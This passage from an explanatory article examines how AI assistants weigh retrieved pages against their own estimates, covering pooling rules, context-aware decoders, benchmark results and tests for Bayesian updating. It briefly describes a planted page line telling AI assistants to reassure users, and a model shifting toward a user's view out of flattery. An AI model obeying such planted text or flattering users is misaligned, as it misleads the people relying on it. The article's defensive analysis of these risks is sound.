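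Much of the shared error arose because the models tended to give each feature's effect on its own, when Zou and Liu wanted its effect with the other features fixed. Removing this part of the error lowered the correlations between models from at least 0.96 to between 0.09 and 0.78, except in a test with randomly chosen true values, where they stayed high. Most of the experiments used only the small Gemini model, and models' errors about ordinary facts may be less alike.

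Repeated answers can also create false confidence on factual questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* looked at hard science questions on which GPT-4.1, an older model, gave the same answer in at least 80% of 50 samples. The model was wrong on 48% of them.

### Training a model to count each observation once

A model can encounter its own statements again within a single task, for example when a user quotes them or a summary repeats them. A system could record where each of these statements came from. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, to use such records.

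Each artificial puzzle has a yes/no question and several reports. Each report states whether it contains a new observation or passes on an earlier one. The puzzle also gives every source's track record, so Bayes' rule determines the right probability.

For example, a source with 8 correct measurements and 2 incorrect ones has an expected reliability of (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.75, which gives its first observation a likelihood ratio of 3. Eight people repeating that observation add no evidence. A second, matching observation from the same source has a ratio of only 2.5, because both observations depend on the same uncertain reliability.

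Ordinary training showed the models the right probabilities for some versions of each puzzle. Huang and colleagues' method added penalties for three kinds of inconsistency. A model's log-odds should not change when a report only repeats an observation. A new observation should have the same effect however many repetitions came before it. The order of the reports should not matter. The results, in log-odds, were:

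| Model | Measure | Ordinary training | With penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Error in responding to new evidence | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | Drift after eight repetitions | 1.01 | 0.09 |
| Phi-4-mini | Error in responding to new evidence | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4-mini | Drift after eight repetitions | 1.11 | 0.12 |

A drift of 1.01 moves a probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while a drift of 0.09 moves it only to 0.52. The models still responded to genuinely new observations, so they did not achieve the smaller drift by ignoring later reports. In a simulation where more confident answers led people to repeat the model's reports more often, the penalties reduced three measures of error by 65% to 91%.

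The penalties may not account for all of the improvement, because the new method also used 13 versions of each puzzle in training instead of 7. The method also requires a correct record of where every report came from. There is no such record linking a model's internal estimate to the training text behind it, so the method can't remove the overlap between that estimate and retrieved claims.

### What an assistant can know about the overlap

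An assistant can only guess how much to subtract for the overlap between its own estimate and a retrieved claim. For most leading models, nobody outside the developer can check what the training text contained. The model can't reliably list that text from memory, and even a complete list wouldn't show how much one page had contributed to an estimate. The model's confidence doesn't help much either. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) found that a model's probabilities looked almost the same for questions within its knowledge and questions beyond it.

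Dates are the most useful substitute for knowing what the model read in training. If a page first appeared after the model's training cutoff (the date its training text ends), the model can't have read it in training. But a new page can repeat old material, so the date of the evidence matters more than the date of the page. An article published yesterday about last year's announcement isn't new evidence, unlike a report on yesterday's safety inspection.

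In Douven's forecasting results, large models' advantage over small ones was 35.8% on all questions but only 8.9% on those resolved after every model's training cutoff, perhaps because the large models had been trained on some of the older outcomes. Even a date after the cutoff doesn't guarantee full independence. Zou and Liu tested the small Gemini model on New York house sales from after its training, so it couldn't have memorized those sales, but it could still have learned long-standing patterns in house prices.

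Many pages also lack a usable date. The Pew Research Center, which published Bestvater and colleagues' study, found a publication date in the code of only 10% to 15% of pages. A date that makes one kind of overlap less likely can make the other more likely. A page from before late 2022 is very probably human work, but the model may well have read it in training. A page from after the cutoff can't have been in the training text, but a model may have written it.

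The best evidence is therefore recent and impossible to produce from memory, such as a new measurement, an official notice or a current database entry. The type of site is a weaker clue. In 2026, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on about 1% of .edu and .gov pages and about 10% of .com pages.

When the overlap is unclear, an assistant can calculate the combined probability twice, first assuming that its estimate and the retrieved claim share no evidence, then assuming that they share all of it. In the earlier example, where the model and the forecaster both gave 0.80, the results were 0.98 and 0.80. An assistant that needs to be 75% sure before acting can act in either case, but one that needs to be 90% sure should first look for a source with independent evidence.

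## Rules already built into retrieval systems and developer guidelines

Developers of retrieval systems rarely describe their methods as opinion pooling, but several of the methods are pooling rules. The original system for retrieval-augmented generation used a linear pool. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, used a retriever to find the passages that best matched a question and give each one a probability. A language model then read each passage separately. The probability of an answer is a sum over the passages:

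probability of an answer = sum of (retriever's probability for a passage × model's probability for the answer after reading that passage)

Suppose the retriever gives one page about the tram line a probability of 0.7 and another page 0.3. The model estimates the probability that the line will open this year as 0.80 after reading the first page and 0.40 after reading the second. The combined probability is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.68.

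The formula, like any linear pool, suits passages that describe alternative cases but not independent reports on the same tram line. Its weights measure how well a passage matches the question, not how likely the passage is to be true. The model's internal estimate has no weight of its own and affects the answer only through how the model reads each passage.

Lewis and colleagues also describe a version that averages before every token instead of once for the whole answer. Suppose one passage gives the line's opening date as 12 March, another gives 9 May, and both have a weight of 0.5. Averaging whole answers gives each date a probability of 0.50. Averaging token by token first gives "12" and "9" a probability of 0.50 each. If the model copies the month from whichever passage it is given, "March" and "May" then get 0.50 each, whatever the day. The system therefore writes "12 May" a quarter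 of the time, although neither passage contains that date. This is the same fault that cost Acme Corp's board money. The weights stay equal after the answer has begun with "12", when nearly all the weight should have moved to the first passage. For answers one token long, the two versions give the same probabilities.

Current assistants usually put all the retrieved pages into one prompt, which leaves the weighting to what the model learned in training. Some researchers have added an explicit weighting rule.

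### Decoders that amplify the retrieved text

*Context-aware decoding*, or CAD, is for models that rely too much on memory when the retrieved text contradicts it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model twice at every step, with and without the retrieved text (the *context*), and compare the probabilities of each possible next token:

adjusted probability ∝ (probability with the context)^(1 + α) ÷ (probability without it)^α

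Setting α to zero gives ordinary decoding, and a larger α favors tokens that the context made more likely. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) uses an α of 0.9, the value suggested for conflicts between context and memory, and notes that running the model twice doubles the computation.

For a yes/no question, the rule is

final log-odds = (1 + α) × log-odds with the context − α × log-odds without it

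The weights add up to one, as in a logarithmic pool, but the internal estimate has a negative weight. If the model reads well, the formula still keeps the model's own opinion, because the log-odds with the context already include the internal estimate. If the model follows Bayes' rule, these log-odds equal the internal log-odds plus the page's evidence, e. Substituting this into the formula leaves the internal log-odds with a weight of one and multiplies e by 1 + α.

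With an α of 1, CAD counts the page twice. The news site's announcement has a likelihood ratio of 4, which should move the tram estimate from 0.30 to 0.63. CAD moves it to 0.87, which would be right if two independent sites had made the announcement. The rule is correct for a model that gives evidence only half the weight it should, because doubling restores the full weight.

The page may instead replace part of the model's own estimate. If the weight on that estimate is 0.5 when the model reads the page, CAD with an α of 1 lowers it to 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, and the estimate no longer affects the answer.

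*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) puts CAD and several related decoders into one family, in which the probability with the context has a weight of τ and the probability without it has a weight of 1 − τ. These are the results for the tram line if the model reads the announcement correctly:

| τ | Weight on the internal estimate | Result | How often the page's evidence counts |
|---|---|---|---|
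| 0 | 1 | 0.30 | Not at all |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.46 | Half |
| 1 (ordinary decoding) | 0 | 0.63 | Once |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.77 | One and a half times |
| 2 (CAD with an α of 1) | −1 | 0.87 | Twice |

A decoder can also reduce the influence of retrieved text. *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts* (2024) starts from the model's scores without the context and adds a fraction of the change the context causes. When that fraction is between 0 and 1, the result is a true logarithmic pool with positive weights.

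*AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) sets α equal to the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between the two sets of token probabilities, which measures how far apart they are. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The decoder therefore amplifies the context more when it conflicts more with the model's memory. In the tram example, the divergence between 0.30 and 0.63 is only 0.08, so the estimate rises from 0.63 to 0.66.

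In larger conflicts, the problem is that AdaCAD amplifies a page's effect whether the page is correct or false. Suppose the model gives a true claim a probability of 0.05 because its information is out of date, and a correct page raises this to 0.95. The divergence is 0.71, and AdaCAD raises the probability further, to 0.999. If the model instead gives a true claim 0.95 and a false page lowers this to 0.05, the divergence is again 0.71, and AdaCAD lowers the probability further, to 0.001.

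*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* criticizes the existing decoders it reviews for assuming that the context is trustworthy, since nobody knows at decoding time whether the context or the model is more reliable. Researchers are still working on faithfulness to the context, for example in *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026).

### The case against any fixed rule

Pham and Tran (2026) argue in *Don't Pick a Winner* that better tuning can't solve this problem. In their model, a system gains a point for a right answer, loses a point for a wrong one and gets zero for declining to answer. It should therefore answer only when its best candidate is more than 50% likely to be right. The share of correct contexts varies between deployments.

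A *fixed rule*, in their sense, is one that doesn't take this share as an input. Its average score is

score = share correct × score on correct contexts + (1 − share correct) × score on wrong contexts

Both scores on the right are constants, so the average is a straight line in the share. Suppose one rule follows the context and scores 70 points per 100 questions on correct contexts and −70 on wrong ones. Another ignores the context and scores zero on both:

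| Share of contexts that are correct | Follow the context | Ignore it | Choose by the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −56 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 56 | 0 | 56 |

Someone who knows the share can pick the better rule each time. Their score stays at zero up to 50% and then climbs, so its graph is convex, or bends upward. The same holds with any number of rules, because the maximum of several straight lines is always convex. A fixed rule that is best at one share therefore scores lower than the informed choice wherever another rule is better.

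The proof assumes that deployments differ only in the share of contexts that are wrong. Wrong contexts in one deployment must look like wrong contexts in another, a condition statisticians call *label shift*. The loss from using a single rule everywhere also depends on how reliably one can tell from the text whether a context is correct. If one could always tell, a single rule would be best everywhere, and knowing the share would not help.

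Pham and Tran apply the odds form of Bayes' rule to conflicts between the context and the model. The odds that the context is right rather than the model equal the odds in past conflicts of this kind, multiplied by the likelihood ratio of any evidence that distinguishes the two sides. A divergence has the same value when the two distributions are swapped. If it is equally large, on average, whichever side is right, its likelihood ratio is 1, so it is evidence that a conflict exists but not of how to resolve it.

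The formula's symmetry alone doesn't guarantee that condition. For example, a model's confidence in its memory might be higher when the memory is right, which would make the divergence larger in those conflicts. Pham and Tran therefore tested the condition on data.

### What happened on GRACE

The GRACE benchmark keeps a question fixed and changes only the context. The questions are about facts in Wikidata, such as who someone's children are, and the context is a set of those facts. Each question comes with four contexts: the original, one that lacks a fact needed for the answer, one with wrong facts in place of the right ones, and one with both right and wrong facts. The model's unaided answer is the same in all four cases, so any change in the score comes from the context. The main results cover 675 questions, or 2,700 cases.

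Pham and Tran ran thirteen existing methods on two open models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and the older, smaller Llama-3.1-8B. None did well on both correct and wrong contexts. With Qwen, methods that follow the context or leave the choice to the model scored 64 to 72 on correct contexts and −57 to −74 on wrong ones. Two methods that rely mainly on memory scored higher on wrong contexts (−8 and −2) but lower on correct ones (40 and 1).

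With Llama, AdaCAD's α was slightly higher, by 0.069, when the context was wrong than when the same question came with a correct context. Among wrong contexts, α averaged 0.375 when the model knew the answer and 0.367 when it didn't, a difference well within the margin of error. With Qwen, both averages were 0.169. A higher α for wrong contexts doesn't help AdaCAD, because it amplifies the influence of contexts the model should resist. The increase may be partly because a correct context often agrees with the model, so there is no conflict to measure.

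The damage is clearest in 267 cases where Llama had a wrong context but could answer the question correctly without it:

| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reader (one ordinary prompt) | 12% | 20% | 68% |
| CAD | 11–13% | 48% | About 40% |
| AdaCAD | 11–13% | 70% | About 18% |
| Pham and Tran's method | 32% | 17% | 51% |

CAD and AdaCAD mostly turned refusals into wrong answers. When the context was correct, the same tendency helped, and AdaCAD scored highest of all the methods, with 66.8 compared with 55.7 for the plain reader.

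Amplification probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the prompts also differed. The plain reader's prompt tells the model to reply "INSUFFICIENT" when neither source supports an answer, while the two decoders used AdaCAD's own prompts. CAD also amplified more strongly than AdaCAD, with an α of 1, but was wrong less often. AdaCAD's own results are better evidence that amplification contributes. Its score on wrong contexts fell as α rose, from −38 in the third of cases with the lowest α to −67 in the middle third and −79 in the highest. The plain reader showed no such decline.

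### A method with an adjustable prior

Pham and Tran's own method first draws out the model's knowledge by having it read the question and the context, then write short notes that confirm, contradict or add to the context. The model does this six times, and a note that keeps reappearing counts as better supported. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true. The model then gets the notes back, worded more or less confidently according to those estimates, and reports the claims in the context separately from its own knowledge.

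The notes matter a great deal. On wrong contexts for questions it could answer unaided, Qwen was right 8% of the time as a plain reader and 67% of the time with its notes. (They aren't an internal estimate in the strict sense, because the model can see the context while it writes them.)

Another trained component, the selector, gives each candidate answer a probability. It learned from data in which 25% of the contexts were correct. If the share is different in use, the method adjusts the candidates that come from the context:

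new log-odds = old log-odds + log-odds of the actual share − log-odds of 25%

I will call the actual share the *deployment prior*, to keep it apart from the model's prior for a particular answer.

The adjustment is exact if the selector's probabilities are calibrated and label shift holds. Suppose an answer from the context has a probability of 0.30 at the original share of 25%, so the system declines to give it. At 50% the probability rises to 0.56, and at 75% to 0.79, so the system answers.

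To test the method, Pham and Tran mixed correct and wrong contexts in various proportions and set the deployment prior to the true share. They compared the result with the best existing method at each share, which they picked after seeing the scores:

| Share of contexts that are correct | Gain with Qwen | Gain with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.7 points | 10.7 points |
| 25% | 25.8 points | 11.7 points |
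| 50% | 21.3 points | 4.4 points |

The advantage disappears as the share approaches 100%, where following the context is already the best policy.

On all four kinds of context together, the method scored 45.3 with Qwen and 35.0 with Llama, against 29.4 and 27.5 for the best existing method. The adjustable prior contributed nothing to this result because the deployment prior was 25%, the same as in training, which made the adjustment zero. The gain came from the notes and the selector, and removing the notes alone lowered the score by 21.7 points with Qwen and 14.4 with Llama.

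#### Where it fails

The method did worse on data unlike its training data. Pham and Tran tested it on ClashEval, a benchmark of 10,942 cases, 89% of them with an altered document, and registered their hypotheses beforehand. With Llama, the method beat the plain reader by 11 points, CAD by 16 and AdaCAD by 21, but it scored −29.1, while a system that never answered would have scored zero. A method that ignores the document and often declines to answer scored −9.5.

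The selector should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, so it would not lose points on average if it were calibrated. On ClashEval, however, the selector gave an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right 18% of the time. Raising or lowering the deployment prior still moved the answers in the right direction.

The method also needs a model whose own answers are reasonably accurate. On 1,000 yes/no questions about housing law, where the model's own answers were wrong 60% of the time, the method scored 2.0 with Qwen, compared with 11.4 for the plain reader. Setting the deployment prior to 99% raised the method's score to 8.8. When the model's memory is of little use, the best policy is close to simply following the context, and the notes make the results worse.

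### Who could know the share of correct contexts?

In GRACE, the researchers chose the share. A user asking an assistant a question doesn't have this figure, but a developer could estimate it by checking pages retrieved for questions with known answers. If 80 of 100 pages are right, the true share is probably between 72% and 88%.

Like a source's record, that share applies only to similar questions, so a system needs a separate one for each kind of question. The share can also change after the developer measures it, especially if someone starts publishing false pages to influence the system.

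Retrieved pages are right less often when they conflict with the model than they are overall. Suppose pages are right 90% of the time, the model is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. In 100 questions, the page alone is right on 18, the model alone on 8, and neither on 2. The page is therefore right in 18 of the 28 conflicts, or 64%, so a developer who used 90% for conflicts would trust the page far too much.

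In 2002, Marco Saerens and colleagues published a procedure for estimating a changed share without known answers, using a classifier's probabilities on new cases. The procedure requires calibrated probabilities and label shift, but neither condition held for Pham and Tran's system on ClashEval.

A rough figure for the share is often enough. The answer that has a probability of 0.30 when the share is 25% passes 0.50 when the share passes 44%, so an assistant that is confident the share is well above 44% can answer without knowing whether it is 70% or 90%. When the assistant has a record for the particular source, that source's hit rate and false-alarm rate are better evidence than an average over everything the system retrieves.

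### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI publish guidelines for how their models should behave. These set goals for the final answer but don't specify how to calculate it. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to have "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning", even where this means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies. They also ask it to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has.

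OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and now organizes it around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model knows and where it is uncertain, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

Calibration alone doesn't determine how much weight a page should get, because a model could ignore every page it retrieved and stay calibrated. The constitution's reference to evidence rules that out but still allows many different weights. The passage about official bodies only prevents Claude from treating their statements as beyond question. It doesn't mean that Claude should discount them, and a transport authority's notice is still very strong evidence about its own tram line.

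Askell and Carlsmith mention guidance on how to "evaluate and weight search results with differing levels of reliability" as something Anthropic might provide separately. Anthropic may use some such guidelines mainly in training, without publishing them widely. The constitution generally favors judgment over fixed rules because rules can't anticipate every situation. Pham and Tran's argument supports using judgment to weigh sources, although, as Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge, judgment is harder to predict and evaluate than a rule.

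The new Model Spec has a subsection called "consider context carefully", which covers how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. That is a separate matter from whether a retrieved page is true.

### Instructions and evidence

Both developers also have to decide whose instructions a model should follow. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that settles conflicts between instructions by giving each one a level of authority. An early version, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, ranks the platform above the developer, the developer above the user, and the user above tools. By default, tool outputs and quoted text count as untrusted data, and any instructions in them "MUST be treated as information rather than instructions". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the hierarchy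 fundamentally unchanged in the October revision, which now lists manipulation by third parties among the main risks.

Anthropic uses the word "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to. The principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and users, so a web page's author is not one.

"Untrusted" in this sense concerns authority, and a source without any authority can still be highly credible:

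| Source | Can it give the assistant instructions? | How far should the assistant believe its factual claims? |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Yes, within limits | As far as the user is likely to know |
| The transport authority's notice | No | Almost completely, about its own lines |
| A calculator | No | Almost completely, if it received the right input |
| An anonymous blog | No | Only a little, without a good record |

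A system that confused a source's authority to give instructions with its accuracy might ignore a correct timetable because it came from a tool, or accept a user's mistaken date because the user is entitled to give instructions.

An instruction can legitimately change which question the assistant answers. If a company tells its assistant to answer only from the company's documents, the assistant should report what those documents support. But the instruction doesn't make the documents' claims more likely to be true, so it shouldn't make the assistant more confident in them.

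Instructions in a retrieved page are also evidence about the page's reliability. Suppose the tram announcement comes with a line telling AI assistants to assure users that the opening is on schedule. The assistant shouldn't obey the line, but should consider what it suggests about the page. Say the line makes it 80% likely that the page is an attempt at manipulation, and a manipulative page would make the announcement whether or not it was true. The likelihood ratio then falls from 4 to 1.14, and the announcement raises the assistant's estimate from 0.30 to only 0.33, instead of 0.63.

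## Measuring departures from a rule

Developers' guidelines don't specify a rule, so a researcher who wants to know which one a model follows has to measure the probability the model assigns to a claim before and after it reads a page. The researcher then compares the change with what each rule predicts.

### The regression test

The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the model a yes/no question in a session without any retrieved text, and convert its probability to log-odds.
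2. Choose evidence of known strength, such as an announcement from a source whose hit rate and false-alarm rate appear in the prompt.
3. Ask the same question in a new session that includes the evidence, and convert the answer to log-odds.
4. Repeat this with many questions and many strengths of evidence, then fit the equation

final log-odds = constant + a × initial log-odds + b × log likelihood ratio

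Here a is the weight on the prior, and b is the weight on the evidence. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, traces this two-weight form to a 1980 paper by Grether. Researchers commonly use it to study how people update their beliefs. For example, *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) estimates a prior weight of 0.68 and an evidence weight of 2.20 for its human participants.

The test must measure both the weight a model gives its own estimate and the weight it gives the retrieved claim. Suppose a model starts at 0.30, reads an announcement with a likelihood ratio of 4, and ends at 0.72 instead of the 0.63 given by Bayes' rule. It may have given its own estimate a weight of 0.5, or it may have given the announcement a weight of 1.3. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) makes the same distinction for people, who can over-update either by underweighting the prior or by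 overreacting to the signal. A second question can distinguish the two explanations. If the model starts at 0.70 and reads the same announcement, it should end at 0.86 under the first explanation and 0.93 under the second.

A Bayesian with independent evidence gives a weight of one to both its prior log-odds and the log likelihood ratio, with a constant of zero. To test the pools, the researcher uses a report as the evidence and replaces the log likelihood ratio with the report's log-odds. The multiplicative pool then also has weights of one and one. The logarithmic pool's weights sum to one, but so do the weights of zero and one in a model that ignores its own estimate and adopts the report, so the sum alone can't distinguish the two.

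On the probability scale, a linear pool always moves the internal estimate the same fraction of the way toward the report, but it doesn't produce a straight line on the log-odds scale.

Changing the source's record makes Bayes' rule and the multiplicative pool give different answers. Suppose the prompt states that this forecaster reports 0.80 only twice as often for true claims as for false ones. A Bayesian who starts at 0.30 should now reach 0.46, but the multiplicative pool still gives 0.63 because it uses only the number in the report.

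#### Choosing the evidence

A model's own estimate of how strong the evidence is can be unreliable. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reports that asking for a log likelihood ratio directly produced inflated answers that often had the wrong sign. Asking for the two probabilities in the ratio separately can fail too. In one experiment in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 96% of Claude's were infinite, which makes any calculation with log-odds impossible.

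Medical-style test problems avoid this difficulty because the prompt states all the numbers. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) uses base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%. In half of its problems, the test detects 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others, so the right answers are 8%, 50% and 79%. The paper regresses the log-odds of the model's answers on the log-odds of the base rate, and the slope should be one. It considers the slope together with the constant and the average error, because a model with a slope of one could still give answers that are too high every time.

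However, a model might handle a 30% base rate perfectly when the prompt states it and still give too little weight to a 30% that comes from its own memory. The stated version tests whether the model can do the calculation, and the four-step version tests whether it does the calculation when the estimate is its own.

For questions with more than two possible answers, Kawada and Kellis compare a wrong answer with the right one. Before showing any evidence, they measure how much more probability the model assigns to one than to the other. They then present the wrong answer as a tool result or a user's suggestion and measure again. They do this with several wrong answers to the same question, so that differences in difficulty between questions don't affect the slope.

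### Which questions separate the rules

The three pools often give similar results, so the choice of questions matters. These are the predictions for a source that reports 0.80, with equal weights in the linear and logarithmic pools:

| Internal estimate | Linear | Logarithmic | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
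| 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

An internal estimate of 0.20 cannot distinguish the three pools, because it exactly offsets the report and all three give 0.50. When the model and the source agree, the multiplicative pool gives a different result from the other two. The linear and logarithmic pools differ by only 0.02 at internal estimates of 0.30 and 0.50, so telling them apart requires an estimate close to zero or one.

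The pools also differ in how much of the gap between the internal estimate and 0.80 they close. For internal estimates of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50, the linear pool always closes half of the gap, the logarithmic pool closes 43%, 53% and 56%, and the multiplicative pool closes 30%, 66% and 100%.

A researcher doesn't know a model's weights in advance, so a single question is even less informative. Suppose a model moves from 0.30 to 0.63 after the report of 0.80. The multiplicative pool predicts this, but so does a linear pool with a weight of 0.66 on the report, or a logarithmic pool with a weight of 0.62. If the same model starts at 0.01 on another question and the report is again 0.80, those three rules predict 0.04, 0.53 and 0.29.

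A linear pool can also look like a Bayesian with a weak prior if the researcher fits a straight line without checking whether the data curve. With equal weights, the average slope on the log-odds scale rises from 0.30 for internal estimates between 0.10 and 0.30 to 0.49 for those between 0.30 and 0.50. A curve in the plotted data is therefore a sign of averaging. Kawada and Kellis checked for curvature in their arithmetic experiments and found almost none, so their models' low prior weights probably don't come from averaging probabilities.

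### Tests that need no answer key

Some departures from Bayes' rule are visible without knowing the right answer or the exact strength of the evidence. The table assumes that the linear and logarithmic pools take in one page at a time with equal weights:

| Test | Bayes' rule | Multiplicative | Logarithmic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping two pages leaves the result unchanged | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
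| Repeating a page leaves the result unchanged | Passes if the model recognizes the copy | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Two independent sources that both say 0.80 give more than 0.80 | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Nobody can predict the change from the initial estimate | Passes if its assumptions are right | Passes if the reports have their stated strength | Usually fails | Usually fails |

#### Order, repetition and agreement

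The order of the pages affects the final estimate whenever each new page reduces the weight of everything before it. Suppose a model starts at 0.30 and reads one page with a likelihood ratio of 4 and another with a ratio of 1/2. A Bayesian ends at 0.46 in either order. A model that gives its prior a weight of 0.5 at each step ends at 0.45 if the favorable page comes first and 0.70 if it comes last. In both cases, its original estimate ends up with a weight of 0.25, because the model halved that weight twice.

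Kawada and Kellis derive this pattern from their single-message results and test it with pairs of messages. Later messages did count for more, and a second message that agreed with the first added less than the first had. The models mostly discounted an exact repeat, which the simple version of the theory doesn't predict.

Repeating the report of 0.80 to a model that started at 0.30 moves the multiplicative pool from 0.63 to 0.87, the logarithmic pool from 0.57 to 0.70, and the linear pool from 0.55 to 0.68. This repetition test works best alongside the agreement test, because a model that always ignores the second page would pass the first and a model that counts pages would pass the second. The two tests should use the same second page and differ only in whether it is a copy or an independent report.

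#### Unpredictable changes

Before seeing the evidence, a Bayesian expects their probability to stay the same on average. Probability theorists call this the *martingale property*, and it is why Genest and Schervish's formula needs an expected report.

Suppose a forecaster always reports either 0.80 or 0.20, and reports 0.80 for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. For a model that starts at 0.30, the probability of a 0.80 report is 0.38. Bayes' rule would move its estimate to 0.63 after a report of 0.80 and to 0.10 after a report of 0.20. Weighted by the probability of each report, these average 0.30, the same as the starting estimate. The equal-weight linear pool averages 0.36 and the equal-weight logarithmic pool 0.37, so both would predictably raise the estimate on average.

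*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests for the property by regressing the change in a model's probability on its initial probability. The slope is the score, which should be zero for a Bayesian. A positive score means the model tends to move further in the direction it already leaned, and a negative score means it tends to move back.

They applied the test to six older models on forecasting questions, debates about values and decisions on academic papers. With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions had positive scores. The average score was 0.04 for forecasting and 0.10 for debates about values. In forecasting, predictions tended to be less accurate when scores were further from zero. The models received no new outside evidence between their first and last estimates, so the results show how reasoning alone changes a model's estimates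 and may not apply to retrieved pages.

The score also depends on calibration. Suppose a model assigns 0.95 to claims that are true 81% of the time and 0.05 to claims that are true 19% of the time, then reads pages that always settle the question. Its final probabilities will average 0.81 and 0.19 for the two groups, which gives a score of about −0.3 even though the model handled every page correctly. Miscalibrated initial estimates can therefore produce a nonzero score on their own, negative if they are overconfident and positive if they are underconfident.

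#### Consistency with the model's own numbers

Another approach checks whether a model's conclusion follows from its own view of the evidence. In *BASIL* (2025), Atwell, Heydari and colleagues ask a model for its prior probability that a claim is true, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, the probability of the evidence if the claim is false, and its final probability. If the first three answers are 0.30, 0.80 and 0.20, the last should be 0.63. If the model's final probability is 0.75, its error is 0.12.

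A user's opinion can be real evidence, so a model that moves toward it may be learning rather than flattering the user. One test separates the two by comparing a prompt in which the user predicts an outcome with one in which an unnamed third party makes the same prediction. If the model moves further toward the user's prediction than the third party's, the extra movement is likely to be flattery. In models that normally react too little to evidence, this extra movement can bring the final probability closer to the Bayesian one, so a smaller error doesn't always mean better reasoning.

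Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, use token probabilities instead of stated ones. For example, they divide the probability a model gives the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" when the speaker's favorite author is Jane Austen by its probability when the favorite is Shakespeare. They compare this likelihood ratio with how much the sentence changes the model's odds between the two authors. Their *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* is the correlation between the changes in log-odds expected from the likelihood ratios and the actual changes.

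A correlation can hide a large departure from Bayes' rule, because a model that always moves its estimate exactly half as far as it should has a perfect correlation of 1. The correlations Imran and colleagues list for ten small models run from 0.48 to 0.74, but the slopes are only 0.30 to 0.48. The slope is more useful for measuring how much weight a model gives to evidence. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the same coefficient both to the beliefs a model states and to beliefs the researchers read from its internal activity.

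Consistency tests can't detect a bad source model. A model that considered horoscopes excellent evidence about tram openings, and updated accordingly, would pass.

### Scoring against the truth

When a researcher builds the puzzles, as Shao and colleagues did, the right probability is known, and the simplest score is the squared distance between it and the model's answer. The logarithmic score penalizes errors more heavily near zero and one. If the right probability is 0.59 and the model answers 0.50, the squared distance is 0.0081 and the logarithmic penalty is 0.02 bits. If the right probability is 0.99 and the model answers 0.90, the squared distance is the same, but the logarithmic penalty is 0.10 bits. The second error is more serious for anyone who needs near-certainty, because it makes a 1% risk look like 10%.

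For real questions, only the outcome is available, so the researcher compares Brier scores:

expected Brier score = (answer − right probability)² + right probability × (1 − right probability)

The last term is the unavoidable uncertainty, which cancels when two rules are compared on the same questions. But outcomes are still noisy. If the right answer is 0.63 and a linear pool gives 0.55, it takes about 560 such questions before the expected difference in Brier scores is twice its standard error. If the right answer is known exactly, one question is enough to measure the same error.

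Counting right and wrong answers is even less informative. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their opinions after an AI recommendation, compares updating rules by the squared error in predicting participants' final beliefs. It reports accuracy only descriptively, because it studies how people update rather than whether their final beliefs favor the right answer.

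#### Why accuracy can't separate the rules

The equal-weight average and the multiplicative pool of two probabilities, p and q, always fall on the same side of 0.50, and Tammet and colleagues prove that the equal-weight logarithmic pool does too. The average is above 0.50 exactly when p + q > 1. The multiplicative pool is above 0.50 when p × q > (1 − p) × (1 − q). The right-hand side expands to 1 − p − q + p × q, so this condition also reduces to p + q > 1. The logarithmic pool takes the square root of both sides, which doesn't change which is larger.

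In the tram example, 0.30 + 0.80 is 1.10, so all three rules predict that the line will open. A benchmark that marks answers right or wrong would give the three rules the same score on every question. The proof covers two sources with equal weights, but a model that gives one source more weight can reach different decisions.

#### What the wrong rule costs

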